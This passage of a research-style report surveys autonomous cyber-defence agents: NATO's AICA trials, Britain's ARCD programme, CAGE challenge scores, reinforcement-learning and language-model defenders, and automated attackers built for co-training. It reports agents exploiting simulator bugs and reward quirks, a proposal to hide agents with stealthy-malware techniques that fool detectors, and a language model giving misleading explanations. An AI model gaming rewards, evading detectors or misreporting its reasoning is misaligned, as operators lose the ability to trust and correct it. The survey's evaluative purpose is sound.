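A harder trial took place in November 2022 at Cyber Coalition in Estonia. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which three of six teams, chosen at random, received an AICA prototype. Blakely led the experiment with experts from NATO's Allied Command Transformation.

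Each of the six teams had to set up computer services at an imaginary military base, along with the simulated power micro-grid that supported them, and keep everything running. If the power failed for more than ten minutes, critical systems could go offline. The teams worked remotely from several countries and did not know the scenario or the networks in advance. They also had orders to stop the other teams from achieving the same objectives, so every team was attacking and defending at once.

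The agent they used was more capable than the 2021 demonstration. It mapped the relationships between attack patterns, network traffic and target systems in a knowledge graph that the operators could view themselves. Blakely's team had planned to add a graph database to AICAproto21, so this agent was probably a later version of it.

The researchers measured total system uptime and collected the teams' own reports. All six teams kept their grids online, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Three teams had the agent and three did not, so the result gives no sign that the agent helped or did harm. The task may have been too easy to show a difference between the two groups on this measure.

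Uptime is a finer measure than whether the grid survived, but six teams are too few for any measure to provide strong evidence. Even if the three teams with the agent had taken the top three places for uptime, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. If they had come first, second and fourth, the probability of a result at least that good would have been 1 in 10. The fact that all three kept their power grids up is also weak evidence. If each had only a 40% chance of doing so, all three would still have succeeded about 6% of the time.

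The experiment's design also complicated the comparison. A team's uptime depended on how hard the others attacked it as well as on its own defence. The teams with the agent knew that they had it, which could have influenced their reports, and the person who led the evaluation had also helped to build the prototype. Random assignment prevented the organisers from giving the agent to the teams they thought were best, but with three teams with the agent and three without, the stronger ones could easily have ended up together by chance.

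### Whether the agent acted or advised

The agent seems mainly to have advised people during the exercise. Argonne National Laboratory describes software that collects data, learns about its environment and advises users on what to do next, and Blakely and colleagues evaluated how much it helped human operators. A press summary, SoS-VO's *NATO Tests AI's Ability to Protect Critical Infrastructure Against Cyberattacks*, mentions acting "without human intervention", but describes the benefit as better decisions about defensive responses. The agent may have had some automatic responses, since Blakely and colleagues list these among the things to improve, along with its interaction with operators. Neither Argonne nor SoS-VO reports that the agent stopped an intruder without human help.

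Neither test put an agent alone against a capable opponent, which is the case IST-152 designed the agent for. AICAproto21 acted without a human, but only against a harmless scan that its builders had prepared for. The 2022 agent faced human attackers, with human defenders making the decisions.

### The twelve challenges

Théron and Kott listed twelve technical challenges that researchers would have to solve before such agents were ready. They left aside the ethical, social and legal challenges. The table compares their list with what the two prototypes achieved.

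| Challenge | Evidence from the 2021 and 2022 prototypes | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the reference architecture | The blueprint guided working software, but several functions stayed empty | Partly |
| Engineer and certify agents | Automatic tests checked each change to the code; certification for military use is a separate and larger task | Partly |
| Test agents, including in full-scale simulation | A test environment that resets easily, and one exercise with six teams | Partly |
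| Fit agents onto the systems they defend | The 2021 version ran on ordinary Linux machines but may be too heavy for drones | Partly |
| Let agents adapt and check their own code | Neither prototype is known to have done this | No |
| Model cyber battles | The 2022 version mapped attack patterns, traffic and targets, which is a start on a model of moves and countermoves | Partly |
| Make good individual decisions | One fixed response in 2021, mostly advice to people in 2022 | No |
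| Make good collective decisions | No cooperation between agents in 2021 | No |
| Learn within limits of memory and processing power | A placeholder in 2021; Argonne says the 2022 version learned about its environment | Partly |
| Cooperate with people and control centres | Operators used the agent in 2022, and the trial showed that the interaction needed work | Partly |
| Stay hidden and survive attack | Neither prototype is known to have faced malware hunting for it | No |
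| Tell friendly agents from hostile ones | No exchange between agents in 2021, so nothing to test | No |

None of the twelve is fully met, and the five without visible progress include most of what would set an AICA apart from an ordinary security product. Individual decision-making is perhaps the most important. Théron and Kott argue that a smart decision is one that wins the battle, because an opponent plans many moves ahead and may retaliate against a response to a single move. They criticise reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for reducing decisions to a one-shot process. AICAproto21's redirection was the simplest kind of one-shot response. An intruder who noticed the decoy could have come back from another address, and the agent would have responded the same way.

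Stealth is the challenge most clearly relevant to attack. Xu proposes hiding agents with the techniques that stealthy malware uses, possibly including methods for fooling the machine-learning systems that detect malware. He also proposes that defenders look for hidden malware with the methods attackers use to find hidden agents. In his view, nobody had studied this reuse of attack techniques systematically. Unlike AICAproto21, an agent that met this challenge would contain something an intruder also needs.

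These gaps are consistent with the expected schedule. According to Théron and Kott, IST-152 expected daily military use to be at least 10 to 15 years away, which from 2019 means 2029 to 2034 at the earliest. In its 2023 report *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the Georgetown University think tank CSET found no autonomous cyber-defence system in operational use and expected the technology to take years.

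Both forecasts predate the general-purpose AI models of 2026, which can plan and carry out long tasks. Such models could supply much of the planning that the prototypes lacked, without NATO having to invent it. A model running in a distant data centre would be less help to a drone whose communications are jammed, so fitting an agent into limited memory and processing power is still a problem.

### Later research groups and prototypes

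Work based directly on the NATO design is harder to trace after 2023. The US Department of Homeland Security funded Argonne to develop its prototype further, under a programme for commercialising technology. Xu counts four prototypes, including AICAproto21, among the case studies in Kott's book, so other researchers were also turning the concept into software.

In Britain, Dstl funded a separate four-year project called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence. Frazer-Nash, an engineering company, led part of the work. Its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter October 2023* (2023) describes the aim as a concept demonstrator that responds to attacks by itself in a military setting. The project was then entering its third year and aspired to "Full Auto" cyber defence, which is close to IST-152's original ambition. It relied on machine learning, whereas AICAproto21 had used fixed rules.

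The STO group IST-163 worked on deep machine learning for cyber defence. It overlapped with IST-152 and was not strictly its successor. The Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG IST-163* records that two researchers from the Belgian academy's Cyber Defence Lab took part from June 2018 to June 2022, but it records no prototype or findings.

A more obvious successor is a new research task group on "Agentic Generative Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity in Coalition Networks", planned for 2026 to 2029. It appears in the Turkish Ministry of National Defence's undated list of current and planned STO activities, *NATO IST PANELİ DEVAM EDEN/PLANLANAN FAALİYETLER*. Agentic generative AI usually means agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The title also suggests a move from the lone vehicle or drone to networks that allies share, where a human is more likely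 to be within reach, but it doesn't indicate whether the agents will act or advise.

This is the only one of the 34 activities whose title concerns AI agents for cyber security. Some of the others deal with problems that IST-152 left open. IST-221 studies how to defend machine-learning systems against deliberate attempts to mislead them, and IST-215 covers the assurance and security of AI, both from 2024 to 2027. The list is unclassified, and its numbered task groups start at IST-214, so it would not show classified work or lower-numbered groups.

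Other research has tested AI as an adviser to commanders. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compares an AI agent's plans for a defensive operation with those of 17 human teams given the same scenario and orders. It focuses on which systems to protect first and where to send people and resources. The study concludes that AI can greatly speed up planning, but that people and machines still need to work together in a complex operation. Seventeen teams provide a much better basis for comparison than six, but the study compares written plans, so it cannot show how well an agent would carry one out.

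### Cyber Coalition in 2025 and 2026

Cyber Coalition has grown since the 2022 experiment. The 2025 exercise ran from 28 November to 4 December with more than 1,300 participants, about 200 of them in Tallinn, according to Fiorenza's *Special Report* for the defence publisher Janes. Participants came from 29 NATO countries and seven partner countries, and from the EU, industry and universities. For the first time in a larger exercise, the allies practised the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, a scheme for helping one another after a serious cyber incident.

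The 2026 exercise was the largest so far, with more than 1,800 participants, according to InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. *НАТО провела крупнейшие в своей истории киберучения* (Николаев, 2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives about 1,300 participants from 29 allied countries. Those figures match the previous year's, so the outlet may have repeated them by mistake. The teams had protected fictional states in earlier years, but in 2026 they responded to simulated attacks on digital systems in their own countries, including energy, aviation and rail. The simulated attacker used methods modelled on those of Russia's intelligence services.

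None of these accounts mentions an experiment with an autonomous agent, but that is weak evidence that there wasn't one. A trial with six teams would be easy to overlook in an exercise of this size, and the 2022 experiment is well documented partly because a civilian laboratory wanted to publicise its software. Allied Command Transformation was still discussing experiments with companies in March 2026. The lack of published results is also no sign of a secret offensive programme. Projects often stop producing papers because the money runs out, the staff move on or a newer technology overtakes them.

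Alliance operators built and deployed agents in a NATO exercise in November 2026 with help from OpenAI, the American AI company, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). The exercise was probably Crossed Swords, since *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes AI agents and an OpenAI product in that exercise in the same month. If so, the agents were built with a commercial supplier's technology and used in training for offensive operations, while NATO's own researchers had not yet shown that the agent they designed for defence could fight alone.

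## How defence agents are trained in simulated networks

Neither NATO prototype is known to have learned how to respond to an attack. Laboratories have mostly tried to teach agents to do this with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Théron and Kott criticised. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes it as the main method of the past five years.

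An agent that learns this way makes mistakes at first and needs thousands of attacks to practise on. Nobody would allow that on a working network, so nearly all training and most testing take place in simulators.

### Cyber defence as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state. A POMDP has these parts:

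| Part | Definition | In a simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | Everything that is true at one step | Which machines the intruder controls and with what privileges |
| Action, a | What the agent does in that step | Analyse, clean or restore a machine; start a decoy; wait |
| Transition, T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | The effects of the defender's action, the attacker's move and the users' activity |
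| Observation, o | What the agent sees, with probability O(s′, a, o) | Alerts, some of them false, and the results of scans |
| Reward, r | A number the agent receives at each step | Usually a penalty for compromised machines and for disruption |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards | Often 0.99 |

The agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action after any series of observations. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

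J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, and E is the average over many games. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of the same penalty now.

The table has no separate row for the attacker because T includes the attacker's behaviour. A different attacker changes T, so the policy that was best before may now perform poorly.

Most researchers train a neural network to go straight from recent observations to an action. The agent could instead keep a probability for every possible state and update it after each observation, but this soon becomes impractical. Twelve machines that can each be clean, partly compromised or fully compromised already have 531,441 possible states between them.

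### When restoring a machine pays

One example is CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition held in 2022. Its network has five user machines, three enterprise servers, and a third group of one operational server and three other machines, with firewalls between the groups, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023). At each step the defender can wait, monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove known malicious files, restore a machine to a clean state or start one of seven decoy services. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) adds that another program imitates ordinary users and sets off false alarms.

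Under the competition's rules, the defence agent loses 1 point for restoring a machine and 0.1 points for each step that an intruder has full control of a user machine. Restoring a user machine therefore improves the score only if the intruder would otherwise keep full control for more than ten steps.

Discounting at 0.99 barely changes this. The penalty for doing nothing becomes 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 0.96 after ten steps and 1.05 after eleven. At 0.9, the penalty never rises above 1, however long the intruder stays. An agent with that setting would gain nothing from restoring a user machine just to stop the penalty, so the discount factor can determine whether the agent tolerates an intruder.

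The agent also has to allow for false alarms. If it estimates a 50% chance that the machine is compromised, restoring it is worthwhile only if an intruder would stay for more than 20 steps. But an intruder may use the machine to reach the operational server, where the agent loses 10 points for each disrupted step. If leaving the machine alone adds more than a 10% chance of one such step, the agent should restore it at once.

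This is the comparison between p × L and C from NATO's design, with the values filled in. A navy would probably not assign the same value to a radar console and an office laptop. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that rewards that combine many penalties and incentives make learning easier but can bias agents towards worse and riskier solutions.

### How the agent learns

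Many of the agents described below learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which typically trains two neural networks together. The actor takes in an observation and gives a probability for each action. The critic estimates the total reward the agent will get from then on. After a batch of games, the algorithm compares the results with the critic's estimates. If the critic estimated −6 at some point and the agent went on to get −4, PPO makes the action the agent took at that point more likely.

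PPO also limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour, so that a few lucky games do not undo what it has learned. With the common limit of 20%, raising an action's probability from 0.30 brings no further benefit beyond 0.36 in that update.

The agents' neural networks can be small. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), each network has two hidden layers of 256 units, and the agent trains for 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps. A trained policy of this size can choose an action in milliseconds and would fit on modest hardware, which matters for a drone.

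### Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme

Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) applied these methods to ships, vehicles, drones and military networks. The defence ministry expects more attacks than it can find people to handle, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025). Dstl wanted to produce a working demonstrator, build British suppliers' skills in machine learning for cyber defence, and find out where the technology fails.

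Dstl divided the work into two tracks. Frazer-Nash managed the companies and universities that built the agents. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, provided the training environments and evaluated the agents, as QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* explains. This separated the agents' builders from their evaluators, which the organisers of NATO's 2022 experiment had not managed to do.

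Frazer-Nash's track included more than 100 tasks worth over £20 million. Just under £10 million went to 33 projects on decision-making, an average of about £300,000 each. Suppliers included BAE Systems, BT, the maritime engineering company BMT and a small data-science firm, ADSP. More than 50 riskier studies explored unusual ideas, including the use of quantum computers and living nerve cells. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, set up a research centre with Dstl that contributed to both tracks.

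The programme used a series of increasingly realistic environments:

- **Yawning Titan** treats the network as an abstract graph of connected points, with attackers that act according to probabilities.
- **PrimAITE** adds important characteristics of real networks, the routine activity of users and more realistic attack techniques.
- **Imaginary Yak** is an emulator, which means that it runs actual software on virtual machines instead of calculating what would happen.
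- **PalisAIDE** is a full virtual cyber range built around a military scenario, where QinetiQ tested agents after training.

The comparison of the two simulators comes from *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025). PrimAITE is public, and *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) cites version 4.0.0 on GitHub.

An early ADSP result was the programme's first in which a trained agent did better than a rule-based defender written with a human analyst, though it came out ahead in only about half the cases. The trained agent coped with an accidental network misconfiguration that the written rules had missed.

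BMT and ADSP trained several agents to defend a simplified version of the system that controls a ship's machinery. Groups of agents did better than a single one. They divided the work without being told to, with one mostly containing infections while another removed them. They learned to win more than 95% of the time even when they received only 75% of the alerts.

Another supplier, Decision Lab, found that some agents' average reward rose during training although they were not learning to complete the task. Rising reward is the usual sign that training is working, so any result based on reward alone could be misleading.

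ARCD ended in March 2025. In July, Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced a two-year successor called Autonomous Defensive Cyber. ARCD had aspired to "Full Auto" defence, but the new contract is for research into situational awareness that supports human users or future human-AI teams. The parts of ARCD closest to practical use were evidently those that help people understand an attack.

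### CybORG and the CAGE Challenges

Results from private simulators are hard to compare, so researchers often use CybORG, an open-source simulator in which both attackers and defenders can train. It is the basis of the CAGE Challenges, run by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between three NATO members (Britain, the United States and Canada), Australia and New Zealand.

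The first challenge ran from August 2021 to February 2022, and Team Mindrake won it, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*. The organisers tested each defender against three attackers, one of which did nothing, in games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. Scores are penalties, so zero is perfect. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in 100-step games the winner averaged −8.09 against the more damaging attacker and −4.58 against the other active one. Defenders lost 10 points for each step the operational server was compromised, so these averages show that the attackers seldom reached it.

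Team Mindrake trained one PPO policy against each of the two active attackers, then a third policy to choose between them. Cardiff University won the second challenge with a similar hierarchical design, according to the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). The design works well if the real attacker resembles one used in training, but otherwise there is no suitable policy to choose.

The second challenge's software also had bugs. *CybORG++* (2024), which presents a corrected version, lists defensive actions that did not work as intended, penalties that only certain attacks triggered reliably, and intrusions that the defender could not detect. These bugs probably influenced the strategies that agents learned, because an agent cannot distinguish a fact about networks from a mistake in the simulator and will exploit either if that earns reward.

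CAGE 3 moved to a drone network with constantly changing links, which called for several cooperating agents. CAGE 4 returned to a conventional military network but kept the team of defenders. Its four parts are two deployed networks, a headquarters network, and a contractor's network where the intruder starts. Five agents defend everything except the contractor's network. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the simulator randomly gives each zone one to six servers and three to ten user machines. The seven defended zones therefore contain 28 to 112 machines in total, and an agent that memorised one layout would do badly.

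Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can send the others just eight bits per step. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using five bits to show where attacks are coming from, two for the severity of any compromise and one for whether the sender is busy. The game has three phases with different rules about which zones may communicate. All five defenders share one reward, which falls when simulated users cannot work, whether the attacker or a defender caused the disruption.

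Two CAGE 4 defenders have become the standard comparisons. KEEP, from the team Cybermonic, represents machines, files and connections as a graph and learns with PPO. It scored −193.68 on the challenge's leaderboard. H-MARL Expert uses a top-level policy to choose between specialised policies for tasks such as investigating and recovering machines. Its developers report a score of −129.53. Rice and colleagues ran the published software and got −191.34 for KEEP and −131.34 for H-MARL Expert, so both scores are reproducible.

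### What the scores measure

The scores are harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues traced 41% of KEEP's loss to a one-point penalty for each restoration, which the challenge's reward tables do not list. In their paired comparison, H-MARL scored about 51 points more than KEEP, and 40 of those points came from the penalty. Most of its lead therefore came from ordering fewer restorations, and users' ability to work differed only slightly.

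Restoring a machine takes five steps, and CybORG ignores any order given to an agent that is still busy, but it still deducts points for an ignored order to restore a machine. KEEP and H-MARL both check whether an agent is free. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell by 146 points, more than all the points it lost in its published result, even though the actions carried out on the simulated network were exactly the same.

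Chance also affects scores, because these policies choose actions by probability. Two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 games differed by up to 14.9 points. Only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard, so the order of the top two may have been due to luck.

Training results vary even more. The audit repaired KEEP's training program and trained KEEP from scratch three times. One run matched the published score and another ended 125 points below it. A laboratory that publishes its best run may have a good defence agent, but others cannot count on getting one by following the same method.

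A gap of a few points between two agents' scores is therefore not evidence that one would protect a headquarters better, though both may still be able to defend one.

### Unfamiliar attackers and changed networks

Rice and colleagues also changed the attacker's behaviour. Their attacker had the same actions as the standard one but gained control of machines faster, returned more often to those it held and spent more time causing damage. Against it, average losses rose about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL.

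Some of that increase was unavoidable, since a more destructive attacker does more damage to any defender. To estimate how much was avoidable, the audit added a simple rule that ordered restorations using complete information about which machines were compromised. This recovered 59% of KEEP's extra loss and 67% of H-MARL's. No real defender has perfect information, but the result suggests that the trained policies could have prevented much of the extra loss.

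BAE Systems found a similar weakness in the agent that won CAGE 2, which was highly exploitable by attackers that changed their strategy. BAE measures exploitability by how much an attacker gains from switching to the tactics that a particular defender handles worst. Training against stronger automated attackers helped, and in one CAGE 2 test it reduced the figure from 39.52 to −12.50, according to Frazer-Nash (2024). A value of zero or less means that the search found no attack that beat the defender, though a better search might find one.

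Results have been more encouraging when agents are tested on networks that differ from those they trained on. The company Trustworthy AI trained agents on 60 network layouts written by the language model GPT-4, and Frazer-Nash reports that they could defend 20 layouts not used in training. In an early experiment in the abstract simulator Yawning Titan, the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, trained agents on a network of nine machines and moved them to a network of 50 machines, where they won 88.4% of games.

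Training an agent on 60 networks rather than one seems to matter, because the agent then has to learn what makes a machine important and cannot just memorise that machine 4 is important. Varying the simulated attackers is harder, because their designers cannot include tactics they have not thought of.

### From simulation to real machines

A trained policy needs other software to run on a real system, such as a ship's network. The policy takes in a list of numbers in the format its simulator used and outputs a choice such as "restore machine 3". The other software has to turn logs and alerts into the same kind of list, restore the machine and report when it has finished. If that software misreads an alert, the policy bases its choice on false information.

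Simulated networks also differ from real ones. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) notes that CybORG simplifies the state of a network, has too little user activity and makes attackers and defenders act in an unrealistic sequence, since a real intruder does not wait for the defender to finish a turn.

ARCD made some progress in closing this gap. ADSP moved agents from PrimAITE to the emulated network of Imaginary Yak. The company Exalens tested an agent on a robot and its network during an actual cyber-attack. The agent blocked connections between the affected machines, much as a human defender might have. Exalens and Frazer-Nash then installed the agent on a Dstl drone system and began field trials.

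BMT went furthest with military equipment. It installed its trained agents on Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system and connected them through software that Dstl had written. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls this a world first for a representative military industrial control system.

These trials show that engineers can connect trained agents to real equipment and get sensible responses. The agents' reliability is hard to judge, because Frazer-Nash gives no success rates for the ship or the drone. The programme had also planned only one exercise with human attackers, lasting five days. Human attackers are a harder test because they can study an agent's behaviour and change their plan.

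As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in everyday use that had learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Organisations instead automate responses with written rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a particular alert appears. These rules are crude, but an administrator can read them and predict what they will do on a network that nobody has simulated.

### Language models in the defender's seat

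Large language models can avoid some of these problems. They already have general knowledge of networks and attacks, so they need no training in a simulator, and they can give reasons for their choices. *COHORT* (2026) presents them as an answer to two weaknesses of reinforcement learning, its opaque decisions and its poor transfer between environments. Direct comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether they defend as well as reinforcement-learning agents.

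Castro and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to control all five CAGE 4 defenders. At each step the model received a written description of what one defender could see and replied with an action and a reason for it. Across several types of attacker, its average score was −2,547, compared with −493 for a team that the researchers trained with KEEP's method. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting important services, the language models did worse than having no defenders.

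The comparison favoured reinforcement learning in several ways. The trained agents had been trained to maximise the reward, while the language model's instructions did not mention it. To get realistic reasoning, the researchers described the task as defending a network and gave no hint that it was a game. The instructions warned that restoring a machine would disrupt users, and the model avoided restoring machines. The instructions also left out the option to wait, although CybORG ignores orders sent to an agent that is still busy. The gap of 2,000 points is too large to attribute to chance alone, even though each experiment had only two games.

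In one game against the standard attacker, the KEEP agent mostly monitored, waited and removed malicious files, and used restoration only as a last resort. An agent running o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, instead tended to set decoys and analyse machines. The reasons it gave generally made sense as security practice, but it sometimes attributed one agent's message to another, so its explanations could mislead an operator who relied on them.

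In ARCD, by contrast, a team of language models outscored a reinforcement-learning agent, averaging −125.4 against −273, according to Frazer-Nash. Tulpa, one of ARCD's suppliers, gave the models separate roles, including detecting attacks, predicting the next move, criticising plans and representing ordinary users. The newsletter does not name the simulator, so these scores cannot be compared with those from CAGE 4. Tulpa still considered the models' use in high-risk defence limited, because they often chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions.

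ADSP tested GPT-4 with no special training. It won 90% of games on the simulated ship system and every game in PrimAITE. It performed as well when the environment changed slightly, but only as far as its existing knowledge remained relevant. The difference from Castro and colleagues' results could come from the model, the instructions, the division into roles or the difficulty of the game, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

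Language models are also slower. An experiment took 4,705 seconds when all five defenders ran GPT-4o-mini, compared with 45 seconds for the trained agents. GPT-4o-mini took about one second per decision. In NATO's illustrative timeline, Blue-17 waited almost ten seconds for advice before it acted, so a one-second delay would not rule out a language model.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle on a vehicle or drone. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning*, a fairly small security model needed 16 gigabytes of memory and took 3.69 seconds per answer on a powerful data-centre processor. The project instead used the model during training to suggest actions to a PPO agent in CAGE 2, which learned faster and performed better early on. The vehicle or drone could then carry only the small trained policy, while the language model stayed at a base.

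All of these comparisons used models from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably underestimate how well a current language model could defend a network.

Switching to language models would also change what determines an agent's role. A policy trained in CAGE 2 can only choose from a short list of defensive actions, and it would have to be retrained with different actions and rewards to attack. A language model has general knowledge that covers attack as well as defence. Its role depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and any restrictions its developer has built in.

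## Automated attackers built to train and test the defenders

When Rice and colleagues replaced the attacker that KEEP and H-MARL had trained against with a more aggressive one, the two defenders lost about six times as many points. British researchers had met a similar problem early in the ARCD programme. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that defence agents overfitted to attackers with hard-coded behaviour, which means they learned how one opponent acted instead of how to defend a network.

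A defender learns to handle only the situations that come up in its practice games, and the red agent determines which ones come up and how often. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* warns that simplistic, predictable or overt attackers produce brittle defenders, yet most training environments still use attackers with a fixed strategy. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* found that the defender's strategy in CAGE 2 varied with the attacker's.

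A good practice opponent is more important in military use. Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, points out that an agent on a remote platform may be impossible to retrain after deployment, and that a military opponent is more likely to have the resources to invent new attacks. Human experts could play the attacker, but they are too scarce and expensive to play thousands of games. Laboratories that want a good defence agent therefore tend to build an automated attacker too.

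It is not certain that defender agents need attacker agents, and *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) recommends finding out. A language model can defend a network without practising against an attacker, but its owners would still need one to test it.

### Scripted, learned and co-trained attackers

A scripted attacker follows rules that a programmer wrote. CAGE 2 has two active ones, B-line and Meander. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes B-line as the strongest scripted attacker in CybORG. B-line looks for weaknesses in the machines it knows about and takes the shortest path to the critical services, while Meander wanders through the network. In the baseline scores in *Beyond CAGE*, a defender that does nothing loses about 219 points in 30 steps against B-line and 39 against Meander. After 100 steps the losses are 1,134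 and 972, so Meander does nearly as much damage but takes longer.

Scripted attackers are easy to run and repeat, but a defender can become very good at beating them. In a version of CAGE 2 with randomly generated networks, the best trained defender in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling* held the scripted attacker B-line to an average of 2 harmful hits per game, compared with 837 for a rule-based defender that restores machines. This result gives little indication of how the trained defender would perform against an attacker that takes a different route.

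Some attackers keep a model of the network and plan their next steps from it instead of following a fixed sequence. Others learn by trial and error, as the defenders do. BT, the British telecoms company, trained attackers of this type for ARCD, with funding from Dstl. According to Miles, they ran in BT's own simulator and started with a foothold on one machine and no other information. They could only discover nearby machines, examine a machine for weaknesses or try to take it over.

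BT's researchers wrote a different reward function for each of several strategies, such as reaching a target quickly or staying undetected for a long time. The attacker trained for speed initially got stuck repeating the same action. The researchers fixed this by gradually reducing the size of each training update, and the attacker could then find and capture its target in a network of ten machines. An untrained attacker failed to reach the target within the 30 steps allowed.

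Miles, Farmer and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that BT had developed the attack strategies with "defensive cyber teams". Miles's poster from that October credits BT's Offensive Security Team. Companies often use "offensive security" for staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses, so both descriptions may be accurate, and a reader can learn little about the software from the words "defensive" and "offensive".

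Attackers that learn are still less common in published research than defenders that do. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) calls them significantly underexplored and argues that a fair test of an autonomous defender needs an equally capable autonomous attacker. One difficulty is that an attacker may need to complete a long series of steps before it earns any reward. Microsoft's public simulator CyberBattleSim was an exception, because its attacker could originally learn but its defender could not. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) added a trainable defender so that the two could train together.

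Training the attacker and defender together, called co-training or co-evolution, gives each a harder opponent as the other improves. In ARCD, Trustworthy AI co-trained them on 60 of the 80 network layouts that GPT-4 had written. The attacker earned points only for reading or stealing files, and always started at the third step so that the defender could set decoys first. It learned to survey the network, exploit services and read files while competing against a trained defender.

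The project's environment, CAESAR, has a simulator and an emulator that runs real software. In the emulator, the attacker gives its orders through a commercial tool that professional red teams use, and the defender acts through a commercial security product. Miles reports a first successful transfer of trained agents from the simulator to the emulator, and says that this approach is more than 1,000 times faster than training in a real system. CAESAR's designers had already written the software that lets their attacker act on real computers, whereas somebody would still need to write it for each of the three abstract actions of BT's attacker.

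The Cyber-Defence Campus of Switzerland's defence procurement agency was the project partner for an openly offensive master's thesis, Landolt's *Adaptive Strategy Learning for Offensive Cyber Agents* (2025). The thesis uses reinforcement learning with several agents to make cyber attacks more autonomous. The agents explore early in training and later rely on what has worked. This work is consistent with the campus's defensive role if the attackers are used for testing.

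### Best-response training

Simply training two agents against each other can leave them repeating the same strategies without making progress. The defender learns to stop the latest attack but forgets how to stop an older one, and the attacker goes back to it. Game theory offers a more systematic method that keeps the older strategies in the training.

Suppose a defender can either guard an important server or sweep the user machines for intruders. The attacker can either go straight for the server or spread slowly. This table shows the damage for each combination, using invented numbers.

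| | Direct attack | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the server | 2 | 8 |
| Sweep the user machines | 10 | 4 |

If the defender always guards the server, the attacker can spread slowly and do 8 points of damage. If the defender always sweeps, the attacker can attack directly and do 10. A defender that picks each policy half the time limits the average damage to 6 against either attack, because (2 + 10)/2 and (8 + 4)/2 are both 6. The attacker can guarantee the same average by attacking directly in one game out of three and spreading slowly in the others. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

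That equilibrium covers only the four combinations in the table, and a clever attacker might do something that is not there. The double oracle algorithm looks for such additions. An "oracle" here is any procedure that returns a best response, the strategy that does best against what the opponent is currently doing. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes the cycle, which runs as follows:

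1. Compute the equilibrium of the current table.
2. Train a new attacker against the defender's equilibrium mixture, and a new defender against the attacker's.
3. Add each new agent to the table if it is an improvement, and start again.

The first table can contain almost anything. *CyGym* (2025) mentions hand-written and even random policies as starting points.

In the example, a newly trained attacker might do 9 points of damage to the defender that alternates between guarding and sweeping. The attacking side would gain 3 points by switching to this new attacker, and that gain is the defender's exploitability. The new attacker would become a third column in the table, the equilibrium would shift, and the defender would train against the new mixture. The cycle ends when neither side gains by retraining.

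The double oracle algorithm ends at an equilibrium of the whole game if every best response is exact. Researchers cannot feasibly compute exact best responses in a simulated network, so they approximate them with reinforcement learning. The cycle then stops when neither side's training finds an improvement, which does not guarantee an equilibrium.

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) applied this method to cyber defence in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*. Their main practical problem was the amount of computation required. Each cycle trains new agents on both sides, and the table of pairings grows quickly. Ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairings, and each must be played many times because chance affects the results.

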